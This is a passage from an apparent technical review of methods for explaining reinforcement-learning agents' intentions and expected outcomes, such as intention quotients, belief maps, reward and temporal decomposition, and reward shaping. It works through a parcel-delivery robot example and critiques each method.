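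A longer list wouldn't fix everything, because the possible increase also depends on how likely the goal already was. The rejected action has an increase of 0.411 because it would have made the lane change certain, raising the intention from 0.589 to 1. If the driver had already been 95% likely to change lanes, the same maneuver could have raised the intention by at most 0.05.

### The intention increase is an advantage

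The small numbers make sense once we express the method in terms of values. Imagine an agent that gets a reward of 1 when it fulfills a desire and nothing otherwise, with no discounting, and whose run ends when it does so. Its expected total reward from any state is the probability that it will fulfill the desire from there. I_d(s) is therefore a state value, V(s). The average intention after action a is the action value, Q(s, a), so the expected intention increase is

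Σ P(s′ | a, s) I_d(s′) − I_d(s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

which is the advantage of the action. These are values for a reward function that the observer made up, and the agent itself may store nothing like them.

The published formula differs from the advantage for the action that fulfills the desire, because it leaves out the reward of 1. When the robot delivers the parcel, its intention falls from 1 to 0 as the run ends, so the formula gives an increase of −1 for the action the robot supposedly wanted to take. Including the reward changes this to 0.

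The advantage has a known weakness as a measure of purpose, which is that its average over the agent's own choices is always zero. What this means for the intention increase is a calculation from the formula, not a finding by Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues. Suppose action a gives a 0.9 chance of reaching the goal and action b gives a 0.1 chance. An agent that picks a with probability p has an intention of 0.1 + 0.8p, so picking a raises its intention by 0.8 × (1 − p):

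| How often the agent picks a | Intention | Increase from a | Increase from b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.08 | −0.72 |
| 99% | 0.892 | 0.008 | −0.792 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 0 | Never observed |

The more consistently the agent chooses the better action, the smaller the increase that is supposed to explain its choice. For a robot that always turns left, the increase is 0. The rule for gambles doesn't help, because it gives this left turn a probability of 1, the same as the other robot's pointless waiting.

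The commitment threshold also limits the increase. An intention can't rise above 1, so an explanation can be based on an increase of at most 0.5 when the threshold is 0.5, and at most 0.1 when it is 0.9. An observer who raises the threshold to get more reliable explanations therefore has to base them on smaller increases.

A small increase is also ambiguous. The cook's 0.01 could mean that it was nearly certain to scoop up the soup or that scooping hardly mattered. Comparing two actions in the same state can tell these apart, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest such comparisons for building contrastive explanations. Subtracting the increase for b from the increase for a gives 0.8 in every row of the table where the agent takes both actions, because the intention in the current state cancels out. This difference, the value gap, doesn't shrink as the agent becomes more settled. But if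 the agent picks b only 1% of the time, there is only about one observation of b in every hundred choices, and if it never picks b, there are none. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't explain what would have happened after an action that the agent rarely or never took.

### Potential intention

Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, criticizes the intention measure for mixing how desirable an outcome is to the agent with how feasible it is. The measure does this because it depends on both what the agent chooses and how its surroundings respond. For instance, a robot that always turns left but finds the corridor locked half the time has an intention of 0.5 to deliver the parcel. So does a robot that can always get through but flips a coin between the parcel and the charger.

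Montese's remedy is *potential intention*, the highest intention the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfill the desire. It is 0.5 for the robot that faces a locked corridor, which is therefore already doing all it can. It is 1 for the robot that flips a coin, which could do much better. Potential intention is the optimal state value for the same made-up reward. It solves the problem of the shrinking signal, because the agent that always picks *a* gets the highest possible score, 0.9 out of a potential 0.9.

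Montese's short paper describes a doctoral project in progress and reports no results for the new measure. The measure can't account for a better action that the agent never tried, because a policy graph contains only actions the agent has taken. If an agent always takes the same action in a given state, its potential intention equals its actual intention for every desire. It would then seem to be doing its best even for an outcome it reaches by accident one time in ten. To find out what the agent could have done, the observer needs a model of the environment that covers actions the agent didn't take.

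### Between the worst and the best policy

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, assume that the observer has such a model. It lists the possible states and actions and gives the probability of every next state. They use software to calculate the probability that the agent's policy will bring about a particular event, and the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could achieve. These give two measures:

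intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

scope of agency = P_max − P_min

The intention quotient measures where the agent falls between the worst and the best policy for bringing about the event. In the example with actions a and b, it equals the probability that the agent picks a, so it is 0.5 for an agent that flips a coin and 1 for one that always picks a. Unlike the intention increase, the quotient grows as the agent settles on a.

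The scope of agency measures how much the agent's policy could affect the outcome. It resembles Amir and Amir's state importance, but it compares whole policies instead of single actions. The scope matters because the quotient can be high even when the agent has almost no control. If the worst policy leads to a collision with probability 0.97 and the best with probability 0.99, an agent whose policy leads to one with probability 0.99 has a quotient of 1, but this is weak evidence of what it was trying to do.

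To judge a whole sequence of events, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the quotient over its states, giving more weight to states with a larger scope of agency. In their experiments, they count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence that the agent acted intentionally and one of at most 0.25 as evidence that it didn't. Both conclusions also require an average scope of agency of at least 0.5. Otherwise, they consider the evidence insufficient.

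The paper's main example is a simulated accident in which a car hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The road is slippery, and a parked truck blocks the view. The model has about 120,000 states. In the accident itself, the quotient was 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18 because by then the car could do little to affect the outcome.

When the evidence is insufficient, they generate *counterfactual* scenarios, which are similar to the real one but differ in chosen respects. Here they varied how slippery the road was and where, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. They kept only scenarios that also ended in a collision, and added five at a time:

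| Scenarios, including the real one | Intention quotient | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

At 21 scenarios, they concluded there was evidence that the car hit the pedestrian intentionally. The quotient had been close to its threshold from the start, and the extra scenarios mainly showed how the car behaved when it had more control. That is reasonable evidence about a fixed policy, but most of it comes from hypothetical accidents. Adding scenarios until the averages reach a threshold also makes a verdict more likely than fixing the number of scenarios in advance.

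The researchers then applied the same analysis to two other driving policies. One had a quotient of 0.14 after 26 scenarios, which counted as evidence that it didn't intend the collision. The other was still at 0.53 after 100 scenarios, so the researchers reached no verdict. In the accident itself, the three policies had looked almost the same.

The results depend on which policies the observer compares with the agent's. Cano Córdoba and colleagues left out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 meters, because a car that never moves would be an unfair standard. Suppose the reasonable policies lead to a collision with probabilities ranging from 0.3 to 0.9, and the agent's policy does so with a probability of 0.6. Its quotient is 0.5. If the observer also includes a policy of staying parked, the minimum drops to 0 and the quotient rises to 0.67, even though the agent hasn't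 changed.

The method also requires a correct model of everything relevant to the event, which often doesn't exist. It needs the agent's policy in a form that fits the model, so for an agent that runs on a neural network, someone would first have to translate the relevant part of its behavior. A policy graph needs neither the model nor the translated policy, but it can't show what the best and worst policies would have done. Cano Córdoba's later thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, presents the quotient as a tool for determining responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm. Investigators may have the access and time to build a detailed model in such a case.

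A side effect can score high on any of these measures. When the robot always turns left, it always delivers the parcel and always wears down its tires, so the intention, the potential intention and the intention quotient are all 1 for both outcomes. A car that drives as fast as it can to arrive early may likewise come close to the highest possible probability of hitting a pedestrian. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only "incomplete evidence" of intention, partly because a policy doesn't show what the agent believes. To tell the intended outcome from the side effect, the observer would still have to guarantee the delivery and see whether the robot stops turning left.

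## Why a single value does not show the expected outcome

Action values are forecasts, so they may carry information about what an agent expected when it made its choice, which counting its later actions doesn't reveal. Each forecast is a single number, though, and very different futures can add up to the same number. The robot's left turn is worth 9 because it leads to a guaranteed reward of 10 one step later. It would also be worth 9 if it led to an even chance of 20 or nothing one step later.

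Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argue in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that nobody can recover an agent's expectations from its values after training. They instead have the agent record, as it learns, the future events that its values come from. Other researchers split values by type of reward or by time. Each of these methods can also split the difference between two actions' values, which shows how the agent expects their outcomes to differ.

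### Two routes worth 2

Yau and colleagues prove their claim with a small example. An agent can first move up or down, and neither move earns anything. If it went up, moving up again earns 2 and moving down earns 1. If it went down, moving down again earns 2 and moving up earns 1. Without discounting, both first moves are worth 2, and the best routes are up-up and down-down. Someone who knows only that the starting state is worth 2 can't tell which route the agent expects to take. Yau and colleagues call this *value ambiguity*. Their theorem is that this ambiguity makes it impossible to explain an agent's expectations after training in any task that has more than one optimal policy.

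The example doesn't support such a general conclusion. In the reviews that NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, published with *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), one reviewer read the proof as a single counterexample. On that reading, it shows only that such explanations are not always possible, not that they never are. Even in the example, the ambiguity lasts only until the agent's first move, which breaks the tie at the start. Once the agent has moved up, anyone who has its full table of values and knows where each move leads can see that it will move up again, because 2 is more than 1.

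The theorem is also too narrow, because a value can be ambiguous without a tie. The robot at the fork has only one best action, but an observer who doesn't know where the left corridor leads learns nothing about a parcel from the value 9. The ambiguity depends on how much else the observer knows.

An observer who has a working copy of the environment could ignore the values and simulate the agent from the fork. The same reviewer called this "a pretty easy thing to do" and asked what the new method would add. Yau and colleagues answer that a simulation shows how the agent behaves now, while they want to know what it learned during training. Suppose the building's managers move the drop-off point after the robot is trained. A simulation would show the robot turning left and finding nothing there, but not that the value of 9 came from deliveries.

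Yau and colleagues illustrate the difference with two agents that play blackjack, in which players draw cards to get as close as possible to 21 without going over. One agent trained well, and the other learned from a small, fixed set of past games. Both hold cards worth 7 while the dealer shows a 5. According to the record of what it learned, the poorly trained agent puts too much weight on going over 21 if it takes a card, which explains why it stops drawing too early. A simulation alone would show that it stops early but would not explain why.

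The reviewer liked the idea but found this evidence insufficient. The blackjack example shows that a researcher can construct a case in which an agent's expectations differ from what would happen. The reviewer suspected that such cases also arise in realistic settings, but wanted experiments to show it.

### Belief maps

The record that Yau and colleagues propose is a *belief map*, a table that the agent learns alongside its action values. For each action in each state, the map, written H(s, a), holds the number of times the agent expects to take every possible action in every possible state from then on. Later occasions count for less, just as later rewards do. After each step the agent updates the map by a rule that closely follows Q-learning:

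H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

Here 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the action just taken and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest action value in the next state. This rule adds 1(s, a) where Q-learning adds the reward just received. Yau and colleagues note a resemblance to the successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993 to help agents learn. They add a guarantee that the map matches the action values.

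Once the robot at the fork has finished learning, its belief map has these entries:

| First action | Left | Wait | Right | Deliver | Plug in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Multiplying each entry in a row by the reward for that action and adding the products gives the action value. Going left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, waiting 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and going right 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.

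Subtracting one row from another splits the value gap by outcome. Compared with going right, going left means 0.9 more deliveries and 0.9 fewer charges, which accounts for the gap of 3.6. Compared with waiting, going left means only 0.09 more deliveries. The robot expects to deliver the parcel in both cases, and the gap of 0.9 comes only from the delay. The action values alone don't show that the first gap comes from a different outcome and the second from the same outcome a step later.

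The map always matches the values, which we can prove by induction. Both tables start with every entry at zero, so they match at first. Suppose they match before some update. Multiplying the map's update rule by the rewards turns the mark 1(s, a) into the reward r and each map into the corresponding action value. This gives the Q-learning rule, so the tables still match after the update.

The map therefore reproduces the agent's values even when they are wrong. When the robot learned with a step size of 0.5, its value for going left was 2.25 after two runs. At that point, its map would show 0.225 deliveries for going left, which matches the learned value (0.225 × 10 = 2.25) even though the correct figure is 0.9 deliveries.

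The guarantee requires that the state and action determine the reward and that both tables start at zero. In blackjack the reward also depends on the dealer's hand, so Yau and colleagues added separate states for winning, drawing, losing and going over 21. If the map starts with random entries, it may not match the values at first, but it eventually converges to the right counts.

Neural networks start with random weights, so the proof fails at its first step. Yau and colleagues report that their method still works well with networks, though the results are fuzzier. This would be hard to confirm just by checking that the map adds up to the action value. A faulty map that predicted 0.3 deliveries and one charge after a left turn would also give 3 + 6 = 9. Errors in entries whose reward is zero would not affect the check at all.

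### What the maps showed

Yau and colleagues tried belief maps on three standard tasks. Their main blackjack agent trained for 500,000 games. For a hand worth 10 against a dealer's 7, the map for taking a card showed the agent drawing until it reached a high total. The most common total was 20, because so many cards are worth 10.

In cartpole, the agent moves a cart left and right to balance a pole on it. The researchers divided the cart's positions and speeds into 162 coarse states. The values they recovered from the map equaled the agent's own, apart from rounding errors. But the map's predictions were spread over many more states than the agent visited in simulation. Yau and colleagues think this is because the simulation starts from exact positions and always plays out the same way, while the agent sees only the coarse state and so can't predict as precisely.

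In the taxi task, the agent drives to a passenger, picks them up and takes them to a destination. Early in a trip, the map overlaid the routes to the passenger and to the destination, including alternatives, and it narrowed to one shortest path as the trip went on. At one point, the maps for the best two actions showed different but equally good routes, an example of value ambiguity in a real task. In another case, the map for the second-best action showed the taxi getting stuck in place.

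Readers can easily find a plausible explanation for a belief map. The paper's supplement compares moving left and right from the same cartpole state for two agents, one trained with Q-learning and the other with Monte Carlo learning, which updates the values from complete runs. For the Monte Carlo agent, Yau and colleagues explain that moving right offers more stability and moving left risks reaching the edge. For the Q-learning agent, they explain that moving right could lead to failure and moving left is more likely to keep the cart in the middle. Both explanations could be correct, because each map depends on how its agent behaves later. But a reader would probably have found either explanation convincing for either agent.

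Another NeurIPS reviewer was concerned that the paper gave no way to confirm or refute its readings of the maps. The reviewer suggested building an agent whose intention the researchers knew in advance and comparing that intention with the map, or using the map to change the agent's behavior. A third reviewer asked who the explanations were for and wanted evidence that those people would find them useful.

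The size of a belief map is also a problem. Cartpole has 162 coarse states and two actions, so the agent needs 324 action values, but a full belief map has 324 × 324, or about 105,000, entries. Yau and colleagues suggest recording human concepts instead of individual states. A chess program could then explain a move by listing a pinned knight among the move's expected outcomes.

### Splitting a value by type of reward

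A belief map can't separate two rewards that the robot receives for the same action. If the designer gives a reward of 5 for delivering the parcel and 5 for clearing the corridor, and the robot does both in the same step, the map has one entry for that step. *Reward decomposition*, which Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed in 2019, separates the two. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as assuming that the reward is a sum of several components and learning a separate value for each.

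For the robot at the fork, the natural components are the parcel and the charger:

| Action | Parcel | Charger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Right | 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The gap of 3.6 between left and right now splits into 9 in favor of left from the parcel and 5.4 in favor of right from the charger. The robot values charging, but it gives up 5.4 there to gain 9 from the parcel, a trade-off that can't be seen from the 3.6 alone.

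The charger contributes nothing to the value of waiting, because this robot will go left afterward. Goal recognition would give waiting a value of 4.86 for the charger, because it models a different agent for each goal. In reward decomposition, all the components have to describe the behavior of the one real agent, or they won't add up to the value of waiting. Using 4.86 for the charger would give a total of 8.1 + 4.86 = 12.96 instead of 8.1.

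The components are only as informative as the designer's labels. If the designer had written a single reward of 10 for "finishing the left corridor", the method would return a single value of 9 for it. In 2021, Lin and colleagues made the approach more flexible by letting users define their own outcomes. Their system first predicts these outcomes, then calculates the action value from the predictions.

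### Splitting a value by time

Belief maps and reward components don't show when an event will happen. An entry of 0.81 for delivery could mean that delivery is certain in two steps or that it has an 81% chance of happening now. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split an action value into the rewards the agent expects at each future step.

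In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two routes have similar values, but the drone would collect the points at different times:

| Route | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

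The drone prefers the coins only because it gets most of them sooner.

To make these predictions, the agent's neural network outputs a list of numbers for each action instead of a single value. The list has one number for each of the next N steps and a final one for all later steps. These numbers add up to the ordinary action value, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The list can't be recovered from the action value alone, since many lists have the same total.

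Towers and colleagues first tried to train the network on the total alone, but it didn't learn the right list of expected rewards. They succeeded by training each number in the list separately. The reward the agent expects three steps from now should equal the reward it will expect two steps ahead after it takes one step, so each number has its own target.

The researchers added the method to agents that already knew how to play Atari video games. A new network learned first from the original agent's stored experience and then from its own play. In one set of runs, it scored 399 in Breakout, against the original's 387, and it also did slightly better in Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. Training was about 10% slower. The new network's action values came close to the original's, but because of value ambiguity, two networks can predict the same totals with the rewards arriving at different times.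 The list therefore describes the new network and may not describe the original.

In Space Invaders, the lists showed that the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps, about as often as it could shoot an alien, and in Breakout every 15 steps. Expected rewards in the distant future were spread over several steps because the agent was less sure when they would come. Towers and colleagues also compared firing with doing nothing in Seaquest, a submarine game. The agent expected a reward sooner if it fired, but after that reward the two lists were nearly the same. The agent would probably have fired soon anyway, much as the robot turns left after waiting.

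Ruggeri and colleagues go further and predict the probability of particular events at each step. Their method, *temporal policy decomposition*, learns how much of an outcome to expect within one step, within two steps, and so on, then subtracts each total from the next. For the robot's left turn, the expected reward is 0 within one step and 9 within two. The difference is 9, and undoing the discount gives a reward of 10 on the second step. Learning these totals lets the method use data from an agent that explores, so it also covers actions the agent would not normally choose.

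One test used a taxi that can run out of fuel. The taxi earns 10 for picking up a passenger and 20 for dropping them off, loses 1 for each move, and loses 100 if it runs out of fuel. Traffic makes a tenth of its moves fail, and failed moves still use fuel. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would most likely pick up the passenger after four or five steps and drop them off after nine or ten. With 9 units, it would most likely refuel first and not reach the passenger until about step 18. It would be hard to guess from the action values that one unit of fuel changes the plan this much.

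Ruggeri and colleagues compared the predicted probabilities with exact ones, which they could calculate because the task was small. The mean squared error was below 0.0006 for every type of event, and they conclude that the explanations are reliable. But the largest error for each type of event, averaged over ten runs, was between 0.12 and 0.28 for actions the taxi would choose, and between about 0.2 and nearly 0.8 for other actions. Explaining why the taxi chose one action over another requires predictions for both, so some comparisons could be badly wrong.

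Each way of splitting a value also leaves something out, as the robot's two value gaps show:

| Split by | Left instead of right (3.6) | Left instead of waiting (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| State and action | 0.9 more deliveries, 0.9 fewer charges | 0.09 more deliveries |
| Type of reward | Parcel +9, charger −5.4 | Parcel +0.9 |
| Time | Second step +3.6 | Second step +9, third step −8.1 |

Splitting the value by time shows that waiting only delays the reward, but it doesn't distinguish the parcel from the charger, because the robot would reach either one on the second step. Splitting by type of reward distinguishes them but doesn't show the delay. Ruggeri and colleagues show how to do both at once, which would give a reward of 9 for the parcel and 5.4 for the charger, both on the second step.

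### What people learn from these displays

Even an accurate display is of little use if people can't tell from it what the agent is trying to do. Towers (2025) tested this in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* with agents whose goals were known in advance, much as the NeurIPS reviewer had suggested for belief maps. Towers trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One got a reward for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for surviving. The fourth lost points for every step it stayed alive, so it tried to die quickly.

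A hundred people from the UK and North America took part online. Each question showed a moment from the game and an explanation of the agent's decision, and participants had to pick the agent's goal from the four. (Septon and colleagues, who had earlier combined reward decomposition with summaries of an agent's behavior, gave people only two options.) Everyone answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, 1,600 answers in all. Someone guessing at random would be right 25% of the time. Participants also rated how easy it was to identify the goal, from 1 to 5:

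| Explanation | Correct answers | Ease |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in similar situations | 53.0% | 3.23 |
| Summary of expected rewards over time | 34.9% | 2.61 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 |

A saliency map highlights the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's choice. The reward summaries came from temporal reward decomposition. The language model GPT-4o turned each list of expected rewards into a short description because Towers expected most people to struggle with the numbers.

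Participants did better than chance with the reward summaries mainly because they recognized the agent that was trying to die, the only one with negative rewards, in 51 of 101 answers. For the other three goals together, they were right about 30% of the time, not much better than guessing. They mistook the surviving agent for the dot-eating one more often than they identified it correctly.

This test favored a display of rewards, because the four goals differed in exactly what the display showed. The dot-eating agent could expect a reward every two or three steps, the ghost-eating agent every 20 to 30, and the surviving agent at every step. Someone who understood this could have identified most of the goals. Towers suggests that participants lacked the technical knowledge to connect the pattern of rewards with the goal. Several said the summaries were harder to interpret than the other explanations,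 and one didn't see how the graph related to the game. More practice might have helped, but participants never found out whether their answers were right, and their accuracy didn't improve during the survey.

The videos worked much better without showing any values. The HIGHLIGHTS clips had helped people tell strong players from weak ones, and these clips helped people recognize a goal. But participants still confused similar goals. When the agent was after dots, they chose energy pills and ghosts slightly more often than the correct answer, perhaps because an agent heading for dots often passes the pills.

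Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. The correlation between a person's average confidence and their accuracy was only 0.16. With the reward summaries, people who felt very confident were right 35.5% of the time and those who felt very unconfident 56.2%, although the second figure comes from just 16 answers. This casts doubt on studies that only measure whether people like an explanation, including Towers's earlier survey, in which 26 students rated videos above saliency maps. According to the thesis's abstract, people preferred explanations about the future in both surveys. In the second survey, participants did prefer the videos, but they rated the reward summaries lowest.

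### Expected outcomes that the agent doesn't intend

Yau and colleagues say that their maps show an agent's "intended outcomes" and that their proofs rule out attributing the wrong intention to an agent that uses table-based Q-learning. But the proofs show only that the map adds up to the agent's action values, and an agent can expect an outcome without acting to bring it about.

The taxi with limited fuel is an example. In one situation, Ruggeri and colleagues compare driving south, the best action, with driving east. If the taxi drives south, it will most likely drop off the passenger at step 7, but there is about a 50% chance it will run out of fuel at step 6. The display shows both events as likely results of driving south, but running out of fuel is plainly not the taxi's aim, since that would lose it 100 points. The taxi drives south despite this risk, which is about as high if it drives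 east.

The sign of the reward settles that case, but it doesn't help with outcomes that earn no reward. The coffee-fetching robot, for example, intends to get the beans but not to wear down its tires on the way. A belief map would list both getting the beans and driving over rough floor as events the robot expects, perhaps with the same numbers. Neither earns a reward, so reward decomposition would leave both out.

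Where an outcome does have a reward, decomposition shows how much it contributes to an action's value, which is the figure required for the side-effect test. With the sensor bonus of 1, for example, decomposition would split the 9.9 for going left into 9 from the parcel and 0.9 from the bonus, which shows that only a guaranteed parcel would close the gap with going right. An observer couldn't have worked this out from 9.9 and 5.4 alone.

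The calculation is this simple only because the guarantee doesn't change what the robot does after going right. Excluding the bonus, the value of waiting is 8.1, all of it from the parcel. If somebody else were certain to deliver the parcel while the robot waited, however, the robot would do better to go to the charger next, which would add 4.86 to the value of waiting. The decomposition shows zero for the charger's contribution to waiting because it is calculated for a robot that still has a parcel to deliver.

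## Correct values that are easily misread

Even when an agent's action values are exactly right, they can mislead someone who wants to know what the agent is trying to do. These values depend partly on choices the designer made for convenience, such as the units of reward and how often the agent acts. Many of these choices change the robot's values, sometimes by a lot, without changing what it does at the fork.

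### Extra rewards that guide learning

A robot rewarded only for delivering a parcel may wander for a long time before it delivers one by chance. Designers often add smaller rewards along the way to speed up learning, a practice called *reward shaping*, but these can lead to behavior the designers didn't want. Klassen (2016), in slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 report by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm on an agent learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding toward a goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

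In a small example from the slides, the agent loses 1 point for every step but gains 3 for each step toward the goal. A step forward therefore earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent can collect points forever by moving back and forth without reaching the goal. Its action values would correctly rank this above finishing. Anyone who assumed that the agent wanted what its designers wanted would mistake that ranking for an error.

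Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses by moving back, so it can't profit from going in circles. To see what this *potential-based shaping* does to the action values, start from the Bellman equation for the optimal values and subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the brackets then gives

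Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = expected value of [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The first three terms in the brackets are the shaped reward, r + F, so Q(s, a) − Φ(s) satisfies the Bellman equation for the shaped reward. With a discount factor below 1, that equation has only one solution, so these are the shaped agent's optimal action values. Shaping subtracts the state's potential from every action value in that state, so the best action stays the best. Klassen notes that the same subtraction holds for any policy. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other form of added reward may make the agent's policy worse at the original task unless the designer knows more about the environment.

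Suppose the designer gives the drop-off point a potential of 5 and everything else, including the end of the run, a potential of 0. Turning left now earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and delivering the parcel earns 10 − 5 = 5:

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the fork | 9 | 9 |
| Value of the drop-off point | 10 | 5 |
| Change in value after turning left | +1 | −4 |
| Gap between left and right | 3.6 | 3.6 |
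| Temporal-difference error for the left turn | 0 | 0 |

The robot makes the same turn toward the same parcel, but the value of its situation falls by 4 instead of rising by 1. The designer could produce any change by choosing a different potential. The value gaps and the advantages stay the same because both compare quantities within one state. The difference between an action's value and the value of doing nothing is also a value gap, so the choice of potential doesn't affect it either.

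Shaping also affects attempts to split a value by outcome. A belief map for the shaped robot would attribute 4.5 of the 9 to turning left and the other 4.5 to delivering the parcel, as if the robot cared about the turn for its own sake.

In the extreme case, the designer uses the optimal state values themselves as potentials: 9 for the fork, 10 for the drop-off point and 6 for the charger. Every state then has a value of 0, which Klassen points out would make learning easy. At the fork, the action values are 0 for left, −0.9 for waiting and −3.6 for right. Delivering the parcel gives a reward of 10 − 10 = 0. The robot never receives a positive reward, yet it delivers parcels as reliably as before. Designers may come close to this case in practice, because good potentials approximate the optimal values. For one grid world, where each move had a reward of −1 and succeeded 80% of the time, Ng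 and colleagues set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the true value.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, liken potential-based shaping to potentials in physics. Moving a surveyor's zero changes the measured height of a hill but not the difference in height between two points. With action values, though, the designer can choose a separate zero for each state, so only differences between actions in the same state are safe to interpret.

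### The units of reward

Multiplying every reward by ten raises the robot's action values to 90, 81 and 54, and the gap between left and right from 3.6 to 36. A greedy robot behaves exactly as before. If one robot has a gap of 36 and another a gap of 3.6, it doesn't follow that the first is more determined to deliver its parcel. (A softmax robot with the same β does become more consistent. At β = 1 it would turn left 99.99% of the time instead of 70%.)

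Dividing the gap by the value of the best action corrects for a change of units, since 3.6/9 and 36/90 are both 0.4, but not for shaping. With a potential of 4 at the fork, left is worth 5 and right 1.4, so the ratio rises to 0.72. The ratio of two gaps in the same state stays the same under any change of units or potentials. For the robot, the gap between left and waiting is a quarter of the gap between left and right.

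Adding a constant to every reward can change which action is best, although it looks even more harmless than multiplying. Suppose the robot gets 1 extra point at each step, whatever it does. Left is now worth 1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10.9 and right 7.3, so the gap between them is still 3.6. But waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10.9 = 10.81, because it prolongs the run and so earns more of the extra points. The gap between left and waiting has shrunk from 0.9 to 0.09. With 2 extra points per step, the robot does best to wait forever, which is worth 20, while going left is worth only 12.8. Adding 2 to every *action value* instead would have left all the gaps unchanged.

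### Converting values into chances of success

An ordinary user can do little with a Q-value of 0.744. *Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) proposes a formula that calculates an action's probability of success from its Q-value, so that robots can give users that probability instead.

They assume that the only reward that matters is a reward R for completing the task, so that an action value is simply R discounted once for each remaining step: Q = R × γⁿ. Solving for n gives the distance to the goal. They then convert the distance into an estimated probability of success:

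P = (1 − σ) × (½ log₁₀(Q / R) + 1)

Here σ is the probability that a move goes astray, which the user of the formula must know. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. The agent must also have finished learning, or the distance will be wrong. Dividing by R removes the dependence on units.

For the robot at the fork, with R = 10 and no stray moves, the formula gives these results:

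| Action | Action value | Estimated chance of success | Actual chance of delivering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 9 | 97.7% | 100% |
| Wait | 8.1 | 95.4% | 100% |
| Right | 5.4 | 86.6% | 0% |

The figure for going right is wrong because the charger has its own reward, which violates the assumption of a single reward. The other two are wrong even though the robot meets every condition for those actions. The formula treats delay as risk. With γ = 0.9, each step of distance lowers the estimate by about 2.3 percentage points, so a robot 44 steps from the parcel would have an estimated chance of success of 0%, even if it never failed. The formula also understates real risk. An action that brings the reward at once, but only half the time, has Q/R = 0.5 and an estimated chance of 85%.

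Cruz and colleagues chose the logarithm to fit the curves from two other methods, rather than deriving it from the laws of probability. One method records every training run and, for each action in each room, divides the number of times it was part of a successful run by the number of times the robot took it. The other learns a second table alongside the action values, with 1 for completing the task, 0 for anything else and no discounting.

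One experiment compared the three methods on a simulated robot that had to find a table in a building with six rooms. The robot earned 1 for reaching the table and lost 1 if it left the floor by an exit. Averaged over 20 robots, the formula's mean squared error against the recorded success rates was between 0.0045 and 0.0095, a typical error of 7 to 10 percentage points. The method that used a second table had larger errors, between 0.0110 and 0.0178. A control, made by adding noise to the recorded rates, had errors between 0.0166 and 0.0271.

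This is weak support for the formula. The recorded rates include all the failures from early in training, so they stay below 100% even for a robot that has stopped failing. The formula's estimate also stays below 100%, but because the table is a few steps away. That estimate would drop with every room added to the building. The three actions also had similar success rates at the starting point, so the test hardly shows whether the formula distinguishes good actions from bad ones.

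In a second task, a robot arm sorted six objects, and the formula gave a 59% chance of success for grabbing an object first and 38% for moving left first. The arm earned 0.4 for each of the first five objects and 1 for the last, so there was no single final reward. Cruz and colleagues also had no recorded success rates to compare with these figures. They describe the network's four outputs as passing through a softmax function, which would make them add up to 1. If so, the outputs weren't estimates of total reward.

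Cruz and colleagues then tried the formula on a real robot with a user, as a proof of concept. One explanation gave a 95.8% chance of success for a Q-value of 0.744, but the formula gives 93.6%. The researchers say that meaningful conclusions would require further experiments with people.

The second table is the sounder idea, regardless of its error in this comparison. It holds action values for a different reward, similar to the made-up reward that turns a policy graph's "intention" into a state value. For the robot at the fork, the table would contain 1 for left, 1 for waiting and 0 for right, which are the correct probabilities of delivering the parcel after each action.

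### How often the agent acts

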